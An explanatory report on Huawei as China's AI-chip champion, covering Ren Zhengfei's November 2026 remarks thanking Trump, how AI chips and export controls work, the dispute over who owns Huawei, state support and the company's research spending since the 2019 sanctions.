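# Huawei as China's national AI champion and Ren Zhengfei's remarks of November 2026

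## What Ren Zhengfei said, and the background needed to understand it

Huawei Technologies is a Chinese company that makes telecoms equipment, phones and computer chips. Ren Zhengfei founded it in 1987 and, at 82, is still its chief executive. The United States has restricted sales of American technology to Huawei since 2019. Over the same years, the company has built a business selling artificial intelligence (AI) chips under the name Ascend. In October 2026, Keith Bradsher and Adam Satariano of The New York Times interviewed Ren at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, in southern China. The newspaper published the interview on 26 November.

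Ren used the occasion to thank Donald Trump, whose first administration began the restrictions. "Pass on our thanks to him," he told the reporters, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump*. He also asked them to tell the story of the "Trump Corridor", Huawei executives' name for a gilded hallway at the headquarters. Amprazis (2026), in *Ο ιδρυτής της Huawei ευχαριστεί ειρωνικά τον Trump*, took the thanks as irony, and the gilding does suggest a joke. But Huawei's leaders argue in earnest that a company that loses its foreign suppliers has to develop its own technology and buy from Chinese firms, and that both improve as a result. In June 2026 the company's chairman, Xu Zhijun, had already thanked the US government for the growth of China's chip industry, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*.

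Ren said Huawei became "a company of our own country" after the American crackdown. He also predicted that China will eventually overtake the United States in chips, but gave no date. He was more modest in June 2025, when he told People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper, that Americans overstated Huawei's achievements and suggested that its chips were still a generation behind theirs. "Huawei is not that great," he said (Fortune, 2025). His forecast about chips depends on China finding a way around its lack of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, above all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Ren was backing the Huawei design framework of that name as crucial to the company's survival because it would let chips advance without EUV.

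Other facts in the coverage come from the newspaper's reporters, not from Ren. By Stan's account, the Times reported that Huawei spends more than US$27 billion a year on research and development, and described Ascend as China's leading alternative to the chips of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Huawei has also worked with Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek, to adapt their models to its chips. The research budget covers phones and network equipment as well as AI chips. Ascend can also be the leading alternative for Chinese buyers while Huawei's output remains far below Nvidia's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

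Ren spoke in October, so he was not replying to the events that formed the background when his remarks were published. Between October and publication, the US government moved to restrict remote access to American AI chips, and a New York jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud. PBS News' *A look at China's technology industry amid AI race with the U.S* (2026) reported on 17 November that Trump was about to travel to China to meet Xi Jinping, with technology a main point of friction.

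### "A company of our own country"

Ren said the American crackdown turned Huawei into a company of its own country. Huawei had been Chinese by registration, headquarters and management long before 2019, so he must have meant something other than nationality.

He may have used "our own country" simply to mean that Huawei now depends on Chinese suppliers and customers. Before the restrictions, its business was thoroughly international. In a transcript published in January 2019, Ren said people used its products in more than 170 countries and regions (Huawei, 2019). A few months later, just after the US government restricted Huawei's purchases, he told Chinese reporters that "we are always in need of US chips" and that the company would not try to grow entirely on its own, according to Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with Chinese Media*. Amprazis, however, describes the Huawei of 2026 as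 having a supply chain wholly inside China and being able to survive without any American technology.

This interpretation fits Huawei's suppliers better than its customers, because the company is still seeking foreign buyers, even for its AI chips. Huawei was preparing to launch the chips in South Korea for the first time in the last quarter of 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026).

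The phrase could also describe a company that serves the Chinese state, and there is evidence that the two are close. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) described Huawei as spearheading Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency in critical technologies. People's Daily interviewed Ren in June 2025 and put him on its front page, which Table.Media's *Trade war* (2025) described as otherwise reserved for senior party officials. A National Interest essay, reposted by Citizen Power for China, argued that such prominence would have been impossible without Xi's approval and that a new bargain was emerging between private technology companies and the party.

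Ren's remarks from 2019 support the same reading. He said he did not want relief from the sanctions if China had to make trade concessions to get it, because the company could not ask for favours that might hurt the country's poor majority, according to South China Morning Post's *Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei doesn’t want relief from US sanctions*. That comes close to putting the national interest ahead of the company's. But he risked little by saying it, since he expected no relief anyway and was confident that Huawei would do well without American companies.

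None of this establishes that Huawei takes instructions from the government. Front-page coverage is good evidence of how party leaders regard the company, but weak evidence of who makes its decisions. The headline of that interview, in the translation ChinaTalk published, was "The more open a country is, the more it drives us to progress", which does not suggest cutting ties with foreigners. In the January 2019 transcript, Ren also denied that any government had ever asked Huawei for improper information. He has an interest in denying it, and his denial concerns spying, so Huawei could still build whatever chips the government wanted without contradicting him.

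A short translated quotation is not enough to show which of these interpretations is correct. The English word "of" can express origin, ownership or allegiance, and the original Chinese may have been more or less specific. Both interpretations may also be true, because a company that can buy only from Chinese chipmakers has good reason to share the government's goal of self-sufficiency. Ownership records, subsidies and purchasing orders are better evidence than anything Ren told a newspaper.

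Analysts also call companies in Huawei's position "national champions", meaning companies that a government favours and relies on to lead an industry it considers strategic, whether or not the state owns them. Ren neither claimed nor rejected this label in the phrase he used. A government may favour a company through subsidies, orders or protection from foreign rivals and get little in return, or it may rely on a company it has done little to help. Lim (2024) placed Huawei at the forefront of China's drive for technological self-sufficiency after a run of new phones, laptops, AI chips and electric vehicles. This describes Huawei's role in that effort, not how much the government favours it.

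### What Huawei sells

Huawei's original business is telecoms equipment, the hardware that carries phone calls and internet traffic, and it has the largest share of the world market, according to *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」／28年までに内製化70％の国家戦略* (2026), a profile in the Japanese business magazine FACTA. It also makes phones, tablets and the operating system that runs them, HarmonyOS. Chinese electric-car makers buy its in-car software and automated-driving systems.

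AI chips are the newest of these lines. FACTA describes Huawei as central to China's effort to make its own semiconductors and says the company is moving beyond chip design into manufacturing, with subsidiaries and affiliates along the whole supply chain. Most chip designers pay other companies to make their chips, as Nvidia does with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Huawei says it wants Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, The Irish Times reported in September 2026. On the same day, AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported that the company plans to launch two more Ascend chips in 2027 as part of its challenge to Nvidia.

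### How an AI chip works

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the parameters through a huge number of multiplications and additions. Each calculation is simple, and AI chips are designed to do many of them at the same time.

The chip's processor contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, holds the parameters and feeds them to the processor quickly. Memory speed matters as much as arithmetic speed because the processor can't calculate until the numbers arrive. The remaining component is the set of links to other chips.

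A recent Chinese model illustrates why the links are necessary. *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026) reports that the state-owned operator China Telecom released a model with 285 billion parameters in December 2026. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the model takes up 570 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take eight H100s just to hold the model. The chips would have to pass intermediate results to one another for every fragment of text they produced, so slow links would delay all eight.

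Links can also make up for weaker chips. If one chip does half the work of a rival's, two might match it, provided the links between them do not slow them too much. Huawei argues that it can compete with Nvidia by joining many processors into one large system.

Programmers use this hardware through a layer of software, called CUDA for Nvidia's chips and CANN for Huawei's. 정 notes that the world's main AI companies have developed their models on Nvidia's chips and CUDA, so a Chinese company that switches chips also has to make its software work on the new ones.

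### Training and inference

Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training builds a model from data. The chips run a piece of text through the model, compare its prediction of what comes next with what actually comes next, and adjust each parameter to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments of text. Inference uses the finished model to produce answers, without changing its parameters.

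Training requires much more computation and memory than inference. A standard rule of thumb is about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text, against two for inference. During training, the chips also have to store the corrections and a running record of earlier ones alongside the parameters. A typical allowance is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 4.6 terabytes for a model of China Telecom's size, which would fill the memory of 57 H100s. Developers use far more chips than this minimum to finish in weeks or months instead of years. Those thousands of chips must exchange corrections at every step, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up the rest. Inference is less vulnerable to such delays because a small group of chips can serve one set of users without waiting for any other group.

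So saying that a model "runs on Ascend" may mean only that Huawei's chips can handle inference. The reported work with DeepSeek involved adapting models to Huawei's chips, which does not by itself imply that anyone trained a DeepSeek model on them. China Telecom, however, claimed to have used 8,192 Ascend 910C chips for the whole process, from the first stage of training through to inference, according to 정, who relies on the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

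### What export controls do

Most of the American measures against Huawei, which news reports usually call "sanctions", are export controls. These require a seller to get a government licence before it supplies certain technology to certain countries, companies or uses. To find out whether it needs a licence, the seller has to check what the product is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the buyer will do with it. If it needs one, it applies, and the government may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Ren was describing this procedure in 2019 when he said that Huawei's American partners were "asking for approval from Washington" and that Huawei would go on buying if they got it.

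Export controls can target one company or a whole country. In 2019 the US government barred Huawei from acquiring advanced components. The 2022 controls limited access to advanced AI chips across China, which constrained Huawei further, as Fortune noted. A government can also apply controls at several points in production. It can block the finished chip, the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, the software engineers use to design them, or the machines factories need to make them. Because of the controls on machines, a company may be free to design an excellent chip but unable to find a factory that can make it.

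A company under such restrictions immediately loses supply. More slowly, its domestic competitors and would-be suppliers gain a customer that can no longer buy the better foreign product. Ren thanked Trump for this slower effect. Two years earlier, at a programming competition in October 2024, he was still talking about Huawei's survival, Lim reported.

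## Huawei's ownership and state support before the sanctions, 1987 to 2018

When the United States restricted its purchases in 2019, Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. According to Hawes, in *Why is Huawei So Strange?*, Ren and five other investors put up 21,000 yuan to start the company in 1987, and it sold telephone switches from Hong Kong to hotels and other businesses in Shenzhen. Ren bought out the other five during the first decade.

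Private companies had little legal standing in China at the time, and Huawei struggled to get its customers to pay. Ren paid a state enterprise to register Huawei as one of its "collective" subsidiaries so that customers would think the city government backed it. Many private owners bought a "red cap" like this, and surveys from the early 1990s found that between 50% and 80% of China's collective enterprises were really private. Wang Jun, a company-law scholar in Beijing, suggests another possible motive in a paper published in English in Pekingnology's *Who Really Owns Huawei?*, which is that a collective might find it easier to borrow from state banks. Huawei gave up the red cap in 1997 and registered as a private company.

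Huawei's main customers were state-owned telecoms offices. From 1993 it set up joint ventures with these offices and with local governments, and let their employees and officials buy shares. A state bank would lend to a telecoms office at the low rates it offered state enterprises. The office would spend the loan on Huawei equipment through the joint venture, which then divided the profit between Huawei and the other investors. Huawei guaranteed investors in one venture, in the north-eastern city of Shenyang, a return of 15% a year. By the end of the 1990s Huawei had 27 ventures, with shareholders from more than 170 telecoms branches and local governments. Its annual revenue grew from about 100 million yuan in 1992 to 4.1 billion in 1997.

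People who could influence their office's equipment purchases therefore made money when it bought from Huawei. Hawes, a law scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, points out that no rule explicitly banned such investments at the time, and that foreign manufacturers had similar joint ventures with Chinese ministries. The investors never held shares in Huawei's parent company, so they had no say in its management. In the late 1990s the government barred telecoms officials from running businesses on the side and required open tenders, and Huawei began buying the investors out.

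By then the company was expanding abroad. It went first to poorer countries that could not afford its Western rivals' prices, and by 2012 it had customers in 140 countries. Phenomenal World's *Huawei the Hydra* (2025), a review of the journalist Eva Dou's history *House of Huawei*, treats a British deal in 2005 as the breakthrough into Western markets. Ten years later Huawei supplied half of Europe's 4G equipment. Dou told Schneider and Ottinger in *The House of Huawei* (2025) that the company had also hired IBM to teach it how to plan products and manage supply chains. Huawei presented itself to foreign customers as a private company owned entirely by its employees.

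### Who holds the shares

Huawei Investment & Holding owns all of Huawei Technologies, the main operating company. Ren owns about 1% of the holding company, and a trade union committee is the registered owner of the other 99%.

The employees themselves are not on the register. They buy what Huawei calls virtual shares, at a price based on the company's net assets. More than 96,000 people held them at the end of 2018, Wang reports. Holders receive a dividend if the company decides to pay one, and their shares lose value if it makes a loss. They can sell only to Huawei. They can ask it to buy back some of their shares each year, and it buys back the rest when they leave, unless they are at least 45 and have worked there for at least eight years. Jiang Xisheng, the chief secretary of Huawei's board, explained these terms to foreign reporters in April 2019, according to an interview transcript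 from Huawei (2019).

Virtual shares also give current employees votes, one per share, to elect a Representatives' Commission of 115 members. The commission elects the board of directors and approves dividends and capital increases. Senior staff have much more influence over the commission than junior staff because Huawei allots shares partly by seniority. Hawes presumes that 32 of the 115 seats go to senior managers automatically.

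Ren has much more power than his 1% stake suggests. He can veto capital increases, changes to the company's governing rules and nominations to the board. Jiang stressed that Ren can block these decisions but cannot make them alone. Hawes compares him with founders who keep control of American technology companies through special shares, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who had more than 57% of the votes at Facebook.

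The union's role has a fairly ordinary legal explanation. Chinese law allows a limited liability company no more than 50 shareholders. A joint-stock company, the other main type, may have more than 200, but it then comes under the securities regulator and needs approval each time it issues shares. Jiang said that 200 was the maximum, and Wang, who otherwise defends Huawei, corrects him. By registering one union as the shareholder, Huawei avoided both the limit and the regulator. It could not register the Representatives' Commission instead, because the government stopped accepting bodies of that kind in 2000.

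### The dispute over who owns Huawei

In April 2019, the economist Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, called Huawei's employee ownership a myth in *Who Owns Huawei?*. They noted that the register names the union committee as the owner. Members of a Chinese trade union have no right to its property, and if the union closes, its remaining assets pass to the union body above it. In their view, Huawei's employees therefore own no part of the company. They have a contract that entitles them to some of its profits.

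Chinese trade unions form a single hierarchy led by the Communist Party, and Balding and Clarke regard them as state bodies. They wrote that if the union's stake in Huawei is genuine, and if the union works as Chinese unions generally do, the company "may be deemed effectively state-owned".

Many readers missed the two conditions in that sentence. The paper did not show that Huawei's union meets them, and its authors said they knew nothing about how the union committee governs itself. Clarke later conceded that the suggestion that the state owns Huawei was hypothetical, according to a note in a 2020 journal article by Hawes. The paper's other conclusion, that employees do not control Huawei, is unconditional.

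Jiang replied for Huawei about a week after the paper appeared, saying that the union has two separate functions. As a trade union, he said, it organises clubs for basketball, badminton and photography. As a shareholder, it only holds the shares on the employees' behalf, while the Representatives' Commission makes the decisions. He said the value of the shares would go to the employees if the company or the union closed. The separation is less complete than he suggested, because by his own account six of the union committee's seven members also sat on the commission, and three sat on the supervisory board, which oversees the directors. He also said he did not know how the Shenzhen union federation, which audits Huawei's union every year, was connected to the union bodies above it.

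Wang made a stronger case on the law. He argued that Chinese courts accept that a registered shareholder may be holding shares for somebody else, and that the rules on union property do not cover shares that employees bought with their own money. He also noted that the enterprises and institutions run by Chinese unions at county level and above had total assets of 51.9 billion yuan in 2017, while Huawei alone had 505 billion, so the national union federation evidently did not count Huawei among its assets.

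In a reply reprinted in Pekingnology's *Prof. Balding has (apparently) responded to this newsletter on Huawei* (2021), Balding argued that the union committee cannot legally own 99% of a company and yet not own an asset. He added that Chinese courts had regularly ruled that employees do not own shares in Huawei or in the union committee. He ended by saying that legal ownership makes no difference because the Communist Party controls everything in China. This last claim undercuts his own paper, because if he is right, Huawei's union is irrelevant and Huawei is no different in this respect from any other Chinese company.

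Balding and Clarke are largely right about the employees. The virtual shares give employees money and a vote, but not the rights of a registered shareholder, and Wang himself concludes that managers control the company. The National Center for Employee Ownership, an American organisation, summarised the paper similarly in *Is Huawei Really Employee Owned?* (2019), saying that employees have nearly all the economic value and no control.

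Wang and Hawes have the better evidence on state control. Hawes found no credible sign that anyone outside Huawei had ever picked its directors or senior managers. But neither scholar can show that the legal barrier would hold if the party decided to take control through the union. Wang thinks such an attempt very unlikely as long as China's existing order is stable, but that is a political judgement that company law cannot settle.

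### How much support Huawei received

In *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei’s Global Rise*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Yap (2019) estimated that Huawei had received up to US$75 billion in state support. The newspaper explained its methods in *How the Journal Calculated Huawei’s State Support* (2019).

| Type of support | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and credit lines from state lenders | About US$46 billion | Face value of the credit available to Huawei and its customers since 1998 |
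| Tax relief | Up to US$25 billion | Taxes paid from 2008 to 2018, compared with the likely bill without state incentives |
| Cheap land | About US$2 billion | Prices paid in the city of Dongguan from 2014 to 2018, compared with average prices for similar land |
| Grants | US$1.6 billion | Huawei's annual reports since 2008 |

More than half of the total is credit at face value, which borrowers have to repay, so the total does not measure what the state gave Huawei. The Journal said that such credit is not the same as a subsidy. Two state banks, China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, provided more than US$30 billion of it as credit lines for Huawei's customers. Huawei said customers had seldom used more than a tenth of China Development Bank's US$30 billion line, although one of its executives said in 2011 that the bank had already lent them US$10 billion.

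The subsidy in such a loan is the interest the borrower saves. In Huawei's first decade abroad, the two banks lent to its customers in developing countries at about 3%, roughly half of China's benchmark rate. On US$10 billion of loans, a difference of three percentage points is US$300 million a year. That is far less than the face value of the loans, but it excludes the sales Huawei would not have made without them. In 2009, for example, Pakistan wanted a Huawei surveillance system for Islamabad but could not afford it. The Export-Import Bank offered a 20-year loan of US$124.7 million and waived most of the interest, on condition that Pakistan buy from Huawei. Pakistan accepted without holding a competitive tender.

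In other respects the Journal's estimate may be too low. It left out property-tax reductions, subsidised raw materials and tax benefits on salaries.

Huawei replied that it had never received special treatment. Karl Song, a vice-president, said any technology company in China, foreign or domestic, could apply for the same support, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei says relationship with Chinese government ‘no different’*. He put research subsidies from all governments at less than 0.3% of Huawei's revenue over the previous decade. The Journal's figure of US$1.6 billion in grants is consistent with this, at about 0.3% of Huawei's revenue in those years.

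Song's defence is strongest on tax relief, because the government offered those incentives to the whole technology sector. It is weaker on land, because Huawei bought more than a dozen state-owned plots in Dongguan, mostly in auctions with no serious rival bidder, for between 10% and 50% of the average price. It is also weaker on Pakistan's loan, which was for Huawei equipment only.

Huawei's competitors also had government help, but apparently less. In the five years to 2018, Huawei's grants were 17 times as large as Nokia's, while Ericsson reported none. Export credit is harder to compare because Sweden's total, some US$10 billion by 2018, went to its whole technology and telecoms sector. Hawes attributes Huawei's success abroad mainly to cheap Chinese labour. Analysts and customers told the Journal that state support helped Huawei undercut its rivals' prices by some 30%. Both explanations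 are plausible, but neither source separates the effect of state support from that of low wages.

### Huawei and the state in "House of Huawei"

Dou's book, based on interviews with former executives, internal documents and Ren's writings, describes a company that started outside the state system and moved closer to it as it grew. In the early years Ren was wary even of loans from state banks. He thought state-owned enterprises were sluggish and feared that Huawei would become like them. Yet he also appealed to China's leaders on grounds of national strength, telling Jiang Zemin, the country's president in the 1990s, "A country without its own program-controlled switches is like one without an army." Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, later attended some of Huawei's contract signings with foreign governments.

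Ren also had reason to be careful. Stone Group was China's most promising technology company in the 1980s, but it was ruined after its founder supported the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and had to flee the country. Dou said entrepreneurs of Ren's generation have since taken it for granted that a successful business has to follow the party's line. In The Diplomat's *Eva Dou on the Secretive ‘House of Huawei’* (2025), she said that Huawei had resisted becoming too entangled with Beijing, but that technology companies everywhere must meet their governments' national-security requirements.

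American officials suspected closer ties. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Huawei was a risk to national security, partly because the company would not explain what its internal Communist Party branch did. The branch had about 12,000 members in 2007, some 14% of the workforce. Hawes found that it dealt mostly with ethics and morale. He also traced the common claim that the Chinese military backed Huawei to a single magazine article from 2000, which a report by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, repeated and embellished. Huawei told Congress that the military accounted for 0.1% of its sales. Hawes relies heavily on Huawei's own testimony, so his account is better evidence that the accusation was weak than that no ties existed.

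The government first chose Great Dragon rather than Huawei to lead the industry. Great Dragon was a state-owned company set up to sell the first digital switches designed in China. But Beijing let several manufacturers compete, and software faults in Great Dragon's switches nearly drove it out of the market. When state-owned companies complained that Shenzhen was helping a private rival, a city official told them they had enjoyed subsidies for years and should ask themselves why they couldn't compete.

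The central government came to a similar view. In about 1998 anonymous accusers claimed that Huawei was evading taxes, and its business slumped. The mayor of Shenzhen appealed to Wu Bangguo, the vice-premier in charge of state-owned companies. The mayor recalled in 2012 that Wu was unsure at first whether to step in, because he regarded Huawei as privately owned. Wu then sent auditors, who cleared the company within weeks. Great Dragon, a state-owned company, collapsed in 2006. Huawei's private ownership did not stop the state from rescuing it, financing its customers and eventually relying on it as a national champion.

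## American sanctions and Huawei's research spending since 2019

Between May 2019 and August 2020, the US Commerce Department cut Huawei off from most American technology and then from the foreign factories that made its chips. Huawei's revenue kept growing through 2020 but fell by 29% in 2021, mainly because its phone business collapsed. Huawei's research spending rose every year and reached 192.3 billion yuan in 2025, which matches the "more than US$27 billion a year" reported in The New York Times.

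### The Entity List, May 2019

On 16 May 2019 the department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List, including HiSilicon, the subsidiary that designs Huawei's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's legal notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cited an indictment that accused Huawei of supplying Iran with American goods, technology and banking services without a licence. That case reached a New York jury in 2026. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

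After the listing, selling Huawei anything covered by American export rules required a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The requirement covered even ordinary commercial products, according to a note by the law firm Covington, *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019). American chipmakers had to stop shipping or apply for a licence, and Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones.

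The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a temporary licence that let companies keep existing Huawei networks and phones running, and extended it until August 2020. Small American telecoms companies needed the time. As many as a quarter of the country's rural carriers used Huawei equipment, according to comments summarised in the bureau's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020).

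After the listing, Huawei could still replace many American chips with its own, as long as TSMC would make them. The export rules covered American goods anywhere in the world, and foreign goods that contained more than a set percentage of controlled American parts or technology. A chip that HiSilicon designed in Shenzhen and TSMC made in Taiwan generally fell outside both categories.

### The foreign direct product rule, 2020

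The department closed this route on 15 May 2020 by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. The existing rule covered certain sensitive products, depending on the country they were going to. The new version, published in the Federal Register (2020), applied when the customer was Huawei or one of its listed affiliates.

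The rule covered both chip design and manufacturing. Much of the software used to design chips is American, and any design Huawei produced with American software came under American controls. A foreign plant needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips made to Huawei's designs if it used machines based on American technology at any essential stage, including testing. Factories could finish chips already in production on 15 May and ship them until 14 September.

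This version still covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could buy a finished processor from another Asian chip designer. The bureau received comments pointing out such gaps. The gaps were also unfair to American chipmakers, which needed a licence to sell Huawei comparable products.

On 17 August 2020 the bureau extended the rule to chips from such plants, whoever designed them. A foreign supplier now needed a licence if the chip would go into a Huawei product, or if Huawei was a party to the sale. An industry association asked the bureau to exempt chips several generations behind the most advanced, but the bureau refused because it wanted to review every transaction. Its one concession was to consider licences case by case for chips that could support only 4G or older networks. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, obtained such a licence that November. Huawei, which had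 helped to develop 5G, launched its main phones of 2021 without it.

The August rule also let most of the temporary licence lapse and added another 38 affiliates to the list, 22 of them cloud-computing units. That brought the number of listed Huawei companies to 153.

### The loss of TSMC

TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders on the day the May rule took effect. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said in July that the company had no plans to ship to Huawei after 14 September, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer after Apple and accounted for 14% of its sales in 2019.

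TSMC could not avoid the rule by giving up American equipment. On its results call that month, an analyst asked whether it might build an advanced production line without any American technology in the next five to ten years. C. C. Wei, the chief executive, said technological progress would then be "extremely difficult" (TSMC, *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* transcript, 2020). TSMC also had little commercial reason to try, because other customers wanted its capacity and it still expected its revenue to grow by more than 20% in 2020.

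Huawei had no comparable alternative to TSMC. Its best option in China, SMIC, was well behind in making the most advanced chips. Caixin reported that Huawei had already postponed its next flagship phone, the Mate 40, because of supply problems.

### What Ren expected in 2019, and how Huawei prepared

In May 2019, Ren was confident that Huawei would survive. He told Chinese reporters that in normal times the company bought half its chips from American companies and made the other half itself, at lower cost. By June he was gloomier. At a public discussion in Shenzhen, he compared Huawei to a badly damaged aircraft. He forecast revenue of about US$100 billion in both 2019 and 2020, roughly US$30 billion below the company's plans, and expected a recovery in 2021.

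He was wrong about the timing. Revenue rose from about US$123 billion in 2019 to US$137 billion in 2020, then fell to US$100 billion in 2021, the year he had expected a recovery. When he made the forecast, Huawei had lost American suppliers but not TSMC. By the time he thanked Trump in 2026, the company had regained most of its lost revenue.

Huawei had been preparing for an American ban for years. The day after the listing, HiSilicon's president, He Tingbo, told staff that the chips they had developed as "spare tyres", in case American supplies stopped, would now go into regular use. These chips helped Huawei a great deal in 2019, but much less after September 2020, because HiSilicon did not manufacture the chips it designed.

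The company also built up its inventories, which grew by 73% in 2019 to 167.4 billion yuan. In July 2020, AnandTech's *TSMC confirms halt to Huawei shipments in September* reported speculation that Huawei had placed very large orders with TSMC to secure enough chips for the rest of the year. Large inventories would help explain why revenue did not fall until 2021.

Replacing American components took longer. In 2023 Ren said Huawei had substituted Chinese parts for 13,000 components and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards over three years. Huawei also replaced American software, putting HarmonyOS on its phones and announcing in 2023 that its own business-management software had replaced Oracle's. Huawei says it has designed 381 chip models and mass-produced them in outside factories over the past six years (Yicai, *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls by Over a Third*, 2026).

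These numbers all come from Huawei or Ren, and they measure effort better than performance. A simple power-control chip that many factories can make counts as one model, and so does a phone processor that very few can make.

### The damage to Huawei's business

The sanctions hurt Huawei's phone business most. Sales abroad suffered early because new Huawei phones came without the Google app store, maps and YouTube that customers there expected, although Huawei could still use the free, open-source version of Android. Phones in China already lacked Google's services, so sales there held up better until processors ran short. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, second only to Samsung. Industry estimates of its 2021 shipments are around 35 million.

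Part of that fall reflects the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. The buyers were a consortium of more than 30 dealers and distributors and a company owned by the Shenzhen government. The sale saved Honor's suppliers and dealers. The American restrictions applied to Huawei and its listed affiliates, so under a different owner Honor could buy American chips and use Google's apps again.

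Huawei's revenue fell from 891.4 billion yuan in 2020 to 636.8 billion in 2021. The consumer division, which sells mainly phones, accounted for 94% of the decline. Its revenue halved, from 482.9 billion yuan to 243.4 billion, while revenue from telecoms operators fell by only 7%. Operators do not need Google's apps, and a stock of chips lasts longer in base stations because they sell in far smaller numbers than phones.

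Much of Huawei's 2021 profit came from selling businesses, including Honor, so it gives a misleading picture of that year. Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* showed a net profit of 113.7 billion yuan, nearly double the 2018 figure. Guo Ping, one of the executives who take turns as Huawei's chairman, wrote in the same report that the company's "fight to survive isn't over yet."

Huawei's revenue barely grew in 2022 but then recovered, rising 22% in 2024. Consumer products and cars grew fastest that year, according to AP's *China's telecoms giant Huawei Technologies says its profit fell 28%* (2025). By 2025 revenue was within about 1% of its 2020 peak. The phone business recovered mainly in China, where Huawei was the largest seller in the second quarter of 2026, with 23% of the market, according to Yicai. Consumer revenue in 2024 was still 30% below its 2020 level, although the 2020 figure included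 Honor for most of the year.

### Research spending before and after the sanctions

The figures below come from Huawei's annual reports and, for 2026, its half-year results. KPMG audited the 2025 accounts.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Research and development (billion yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 288.2 | 40.8 | 14.2% |
| 2015 | 395.0 | 59.6 | 15.1% |
| 2016 | 521.6 | 76.4 | 14.6% |
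| 2017 | 603.6 | 89.7 | 14.9% |
| 2018 | 721.2 | 101.5 | 14.1% |
| 2019 | 858.8 | 131.7 | 15.3% |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 141.9 | 15.9% |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 142.7 | 22.4% |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 161.5 | 25.1% |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 164.7 | 23.4% |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 179.7 | 20.8% |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 192.3 | 21.8% |
| First half of 2026 | 467.8 | 121.4 | 25.9% |

The Times figure is correct for 2025. Huawei (2026) converts its accounts at the year-end exchange rate of 6.9906 yuan to the dollar, so its 2025 research spending of 192.3 billion yuan comes to US$27.5 billion. At the year's average rate of about 7.2, it would be slightly less than US$27 billion. The figure was somewhat out of date by the time the interview appeared, as Huawei spent about 217 billion yuan in the 12 months to June 2026, or roughly US$32 billion at the mid-2026 exchange rate.

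Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the sanctions began. It rose by an average of 26% a year from 2014 to 2018, and by 10% a year from 2018 to 2025. The average annual increase also fell in yuan, from 15 billion to 13 billion. The largest annual increase, 30 billion yuan, came in 2019. Some of that was probably a response to the Entity List, but Huawei was not listed until May, and its research budget had already been growing quickly for years.

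Research spending rose as a share of revenue because revenue growth slowed even more than research growth, from 26% a year to 3%. Huawei spent 22.4% of its revenue on research in 2021, up from 15.9% the year before, but the amount increased by only 0.8 billion yuan. The annual report's line that "the harder things get, the more we invest" therefore overstates how much Huawei raised its spending that year.

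Still, Huawei chose to protect its research budget. If it had kept spending 14.1% of revenue, as it did in 2018, its 2025 budget would have been about 124 billion yuan, 68 billion less than it spent. Huawei's net profit in 2025 was 68 billion yuan, only a little higher than in 2018, so a company with outside shareholders might have found the extra spending harder to justify.

Research spending accelerated again in 2026. It rose 25% in the first half from a year earlier, close to the growth rate before the sanctions, but net profit fell by 36%. A source close to Huawei told Yicai that research spending and higher memory chip prices had reduced earnings. Huawei's operations used 39.9 billion yuan of cash in those six months, after generating 31.2 billion a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026). Part of the cash went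 into inventories, which rose by 42%. Huawei can't keep increasing its research budget at this rate for long unless revenue grows faster or it accepts much lower profits.

### What the US$27 billion pays for

The total covers chips, phones, network equipment, cloud computing and in-car systems. Some coverage of Ren's interview missed this. Amprazis, for example, presented the 27 billion as investment in chips. Huawei does not break the total down by business in its annual reports, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it goes to AI.

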